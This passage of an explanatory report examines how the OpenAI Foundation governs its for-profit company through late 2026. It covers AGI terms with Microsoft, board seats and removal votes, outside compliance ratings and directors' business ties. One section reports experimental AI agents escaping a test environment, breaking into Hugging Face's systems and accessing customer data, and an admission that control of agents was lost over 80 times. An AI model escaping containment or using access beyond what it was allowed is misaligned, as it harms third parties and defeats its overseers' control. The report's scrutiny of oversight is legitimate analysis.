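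The coalition thought oversight might even work better in practice under the new arrangement than under the old one. The attorneys general had lost some authority over the business because the nonprofit now controlled less of it, but they had gained specific terms to enforce and a schedule of meetings. Whitmer called the outcome clearly better than the 2024 plan, arguably better than how OpenAI had been operating, and a bad deal compared with what it should have been. He also raised the possibility, without claiming it was true, that OpenAI had made an extreme first offer so that critics would welcome a compromise.

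### Who governs AGI

The coalition's greatest regret concerned AGI. Altman had told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would not cover AGI. The nonprofit could therefore have decided not to sell AGI if that was best for humanity.

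The recapitalization ended this arrangement. The Foundation now has the same powers over AGI as over any other product. It chooses the directors, and its committee can intervene on safety and security. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that, under the October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to products would last through 2032, even after AGI. Transformer wrote that Microsoft would reportedly keep receiving roughly 20% of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI.

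On 27 April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft changed these terms again. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison (2026) took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same. Two months earlier, the companies had said that their definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged.

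Building AGI therefore no longer appears to change Microsoft's payments or product rights. The safety terms also have a gap, because the committee oversees the Foundation and the affiliates it controls, which do not include Microsoft. The committee might stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but its stated powers do not cover how Microsoft uses a model it already has a licence for. Whitmer found it hard to see how OpenAI could ensure that AGI benefits everyone while licensing it to a company OpenAI does not control.

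How much this matters depends on what AGI turns out to be. If AGI arrives suddenly and gives its owner enormous power, the public has lost a charity's right to decide how to use AGI. If AI improves gradually and its benefits spread through ordinary products, the nonprofit may never have needed to take over. Whitmer thought the sudden case was likely enough that the loss still troubled him.

### The word "safely"

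The wording of OpenAI's mission caused a further dispute. US charities describe their mission in an annual tax filing, Form 990. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had changed this description six times in nine filings, and that the 2025 form removed all references to safety, including the word "safely". Critics could reasonably ask why the charity removed them just as it was promising two states to put safety first.

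The certificate of incorporation, not the description on a tax form, determines the nonprofit's legal purpose. In the 2020 version, which Wiblin read out on 80,000 Hours, that purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The word "safely" appears in a later sentence, which allows the nonprofit to support efforts to "safely develop and distribute" the technology. Paragraph 3 of the California memorandum left the certificate's mission unchanged, and Not For Private Gain found no public change to it by September 2026.

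The new tax wording did not weaken the directors' legal duties, though it may reflect OpenAI's priorities. The duties did not change because the mission-only rule refers to the mission in the certificate. A system that harmed people on a large scale would also fail to benefit all of humanity, whether or not the mission statement included the word "safely".

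## November 2025 to December 2026: how the power has been used

In the thirteen months after the recapitalization, the Foundation added two directors to the company's board and is not known to have removed any. The economist Larry Summers resigned in November 2025. The Safety and Security Committee was more active, as its chair told a court in May 2026.

### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

Musk had sued to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership and undo its conversion to a for-profit business, and the case reached a federal jury in spring 2026. Kolter testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions its questions or requests for data had delayed a model before the final review. He also said that the committee had met no pushback, according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain.

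This is the best public evidence that the nonprofit has restrained the business since November 2023. But outsiders do not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The committee existed before the agreements with the attorneys general, so some of the delays may have come earlier. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they could easily accept.

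Taylor, who chairs both boards, also testified. A lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it did not, and said that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objected that this ignored the Foundation's duty to oversee the company. It is worrying that the chair of the overseeing board credited the company with ensuring safety, although he was answering a question about research, and the Foundation isn't expected to run a laboratory.

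The judge dismissed Musk's case after the jury found that he had sued too late, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The dismissal left OpenAI's structure unchanged. Because the verdict was about timing, it did not settle whether the conversion was proper or whether the Foundation's control is strong enough.

### New directors

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince would join both boards. Vélez founded and runs the digital bank Nubank, and Vince is chairman and chief executive of the bank BNY. Taylor said their experience would matter "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world". In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) saw the appointments as preparation for a stock market listing. Preparing for a listing is a reasonable use of the power to appoint, but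 the appointments added two more directors who sit on both boards when the Foundation still had only one director who sat on its board alone.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano became the second nonprofit-only director on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. If the committee's four earlier members all stayed, it now has five members, including two nonprofit-only directors.

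Christiano's appointment clearly met the Delaware condition. It did not meet the strictest reading of the California condition, under which a shared director had to leave the company's board. But even the *OpenAI Report Card*, a later assessment by critics, accepted that the appointment was enough.

Christiano is unusually worried about AI risk for a director of an AI company's parent. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, though he stressed that these were subjective estimates. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He said developers should slow down if necessary, and the world should judge them by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, outsiders can learn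 little from his appointment until they can see what the committee does.

### How many votes a removal needs

The Foundation's board now has eleven members. Nine also sit on OpenAI Group's board: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Nakasone, Seligman, Vélez, Vince and the physician Sue Desmond-Hellmann. Kolter and Christiano sit only on the Foundation's board.

If removing a company director takes a simple majority of the Foundation's eleven directors, Kolter and Christiano would need four of the nine shared directors to join them to reach six votes. In June 2026, when the Foundation's board had eight members, Kolter would have needed four of the seven shared directors. After Vélez and Vince joined, he would have needed five of nine. Christiano's arrival reduced that to four.

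OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so it is unclear whether a shared director must abstain from a vote on their own seat. If one director abstained, a majority of the remaining ten would still be six. If all nine shared directors had to abstain from a vote on replacing the company's whole board, only Kolter and Christiano could vote, and two directors out of eleven might be too few to make a valid decision.

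Dismissing Altman as chief executive has also become slightly harder, because the company's board now has eight non-employee directors instead of seven. If the October 2025 bylaws still apply, six of them would have to agree, up from five.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped an isolated testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 AI agents, programs that use AI models to act with little human direction, took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets.

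OpenAI had warnings, but it realised that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Not For Private Gain, citing OpenAI's own account, reports that staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained access to other organisations' systems during tests, but Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious.

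OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings, or whether the committee had any say in how OpenAI tested these models. The committee has express power to halt a model's release, but OpenAI had not released these models, so waiting for the final review before release would have been too late to prevent this attack.

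Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, partly because of the incident. The evidence is indirect, because the rule binds the company's directors and nothing public shows that they decided to continue the tests or put profit first. If employees never told them about the warnings, the failure was in reporting. Appointing new directors would not by itself fix that, though the Foundation could choose people who would insist on hearing about such warnings early.

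### California's investigation and lawsuit

Bonta opened an investigation in early September and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). His office subpoenaed OpenAI for information on 30 September. On 16 November he sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

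In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

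The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. Bonta's office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If this is true, it weakens the case for the October 2025 agreements, which rely heavily on the attorneys general learning about problems from OpenAI.

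OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that California's suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

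Bonta is suing under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not for breach of the memorandum. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation imposed on each defendant. If he wins, the court can act on the company directly, whether or not the Foundation replaces any directors. But as a defendant, the Foundation now has its own legal reason to look more closely at how the company tests its models.

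Bonta's complaint also includes a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which he attributes to current and former OpenAI employees. The same words appear in Christiano's statement on joining the board, so Bonta may be using a Foundation director's own warning against the Foundation.

### Two outside assessments

Two groups of critics have assessed how well OpenAI has kept its promises. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on twenty conditions in the agreements. It apparently finished in early September, before Christiano's appointment. The table groups its ratings.

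| Rating | Conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Control through Class N stock; the committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Notice to the attorneys general; training for shared directors |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule; staff and resources; a majority of independent directors |
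| Uncertain or too early to judge | 3 | The company's board committees; the second nonprofit-only director; the annual report |

"Presumed compliant" mostly means that the coalition saw no public sign of a breach, so the eight ratings in that row are weak evidence that OpenAI complied. The coalition accepted that the Foundation still had its formal control but doubted that the Foundation was using that control enough. It also faulted OpenAI for leaving its Preparedness Framework, the policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, unchanged since April 2025. The framework did not reflect the committee's power to stop a release. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it would update the framework, and it paused some training and testing until it could secure them better.

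The *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, grades OpenAI on its duties under the law and the California memorandum. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of groups sceptical of the company, probably wrote it. The Report Card mentions a letter its authors sent to Bonta in May 2026, and an Economic Security Project press release describes a letter from EyesOnOpenAI on the same subject that month.

The *OpenAI Report Card* says that on control, OpenAI "met the minimum requirements" but "not the intent". It dismisses Christiano's appointment as a last-minute step that looked like public relations. This seems too harsh, because OpenAI met the deadline with weeks to spare, and a director chosen partly for public relations can still be a good overseer. The report card's more important point is that nine of the eleven directors still serve on both boards.

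The authors also criticise OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams. In one place they say all four were dissolved after the restructuring, but elsewhere they say this happened over roughly two years, so at least some of the dissolutions probably came before the agreements. Other staff may still do the teams' work, but the committee is more dependent on whoever remains.

Both groups had campaigned over the restructuring, and neither could see confidential documents. Their factual findings are mostly easy to check, but their judgments about intent deserve more caution.

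### Directors' business ties

Six of the eleven Foundation directors have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, by Not For Private Gain's account:

- Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers, including the fusion company Helion Energy.
- Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer.
- Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.
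- Vélez and Vince run banks that are customers.

All six also sit on the company's board. If these ties disqualified them as independent, only three of the company's nine directors would be independent, although the agreements require a majority. A similar count in October 2025 gave four of eight. The company's board may reasonably decide that a director is still independent if his or her bank buys software. The ties still matter to the power of removal, because the five Foundation directors without such ties would be one vote short if they all voted to remove someone.

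The trial revealed more of these dealings. About two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held shares, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Altman also had a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion while OpenAI was negotiating to buy electricity from it. His stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion in total.

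EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate the Cerebras contract (Russell, *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*). A US House committee opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings. None of this proves that a director made a bad decision for private gain. A deal that is good for OpenAI can also enrich a director, so it matters who approves it and whether directors with a financial interest in it take part.

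### Money without an oversight staff

The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. According to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), a tax filing showed that the Foundation held about $167 billion at the end of 2025. About $140.2 billion of this was equity in the company, and the other $26.8 billion was rights to more shares, presumably the warrant. The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and gave away about $41 million that year.

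The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, when it also announced that it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. The hires included the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who leads its work on making society more resilient to AI. Not For Private Gain, however, found no public evidence of any employee whose job was to help the Foundation oversee the company. Most of the Foundation's wealth is in shares, which it may not be able to sell quickly. But a team of several dozen experts would cost a tiny fraction of its planned grants, so the lack of oversight staff looks like a choice.

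In September the Foundation also had no chief executive, and the company had not published its first annual report on the mission. At the start of October, the news on the Foundation's home page included Christiano's appointment but no chief executive or mission report. The report was due in late October, and it is unclear whether the company published it on time. The report could resolve many of the questions about the committee, including what its members knew before the Hugging Face attack.

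### The planned listing

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI said it had confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. It had not decided on timing, according to the Associated Press. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's power over directors. New investors would buy ordinary shares, and the Foundation would keep its Class N stock unless it agreed to give it up. The approval and notice rules in the agreement with the California Attorney General would still protect that stock. The danger is that bankers or large investors might press for changes and that the Foundation's board, most of whose members also run the company being listed, might agree. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm publicly that the Class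 N rights and the committee's contract will remain in force after a listing.

Selling new shares would also shrink the Foundation's ordinary stake, and that stake helps it block investors who want to remove a director. This may already have happened in March 2026, when OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%. Investors would then need about 86% of the other votes to remove a director over the Foundation's opposition, down from 90%. In practice, though, removal could become harder after a listing, because many small shareholders never vote.

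Anthropic is also preparing to go public. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of its board, and a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The OpenAI Foundation has the stronger power on paper because it appoints every company director. But the trust's members cannot directly hold Anthropic's stock, Fortune reported in October 2026, which gives them less reason to favour investors. They have less to gain personally from a rising share price than several of the Foundation's directors do from OpenAI's business.
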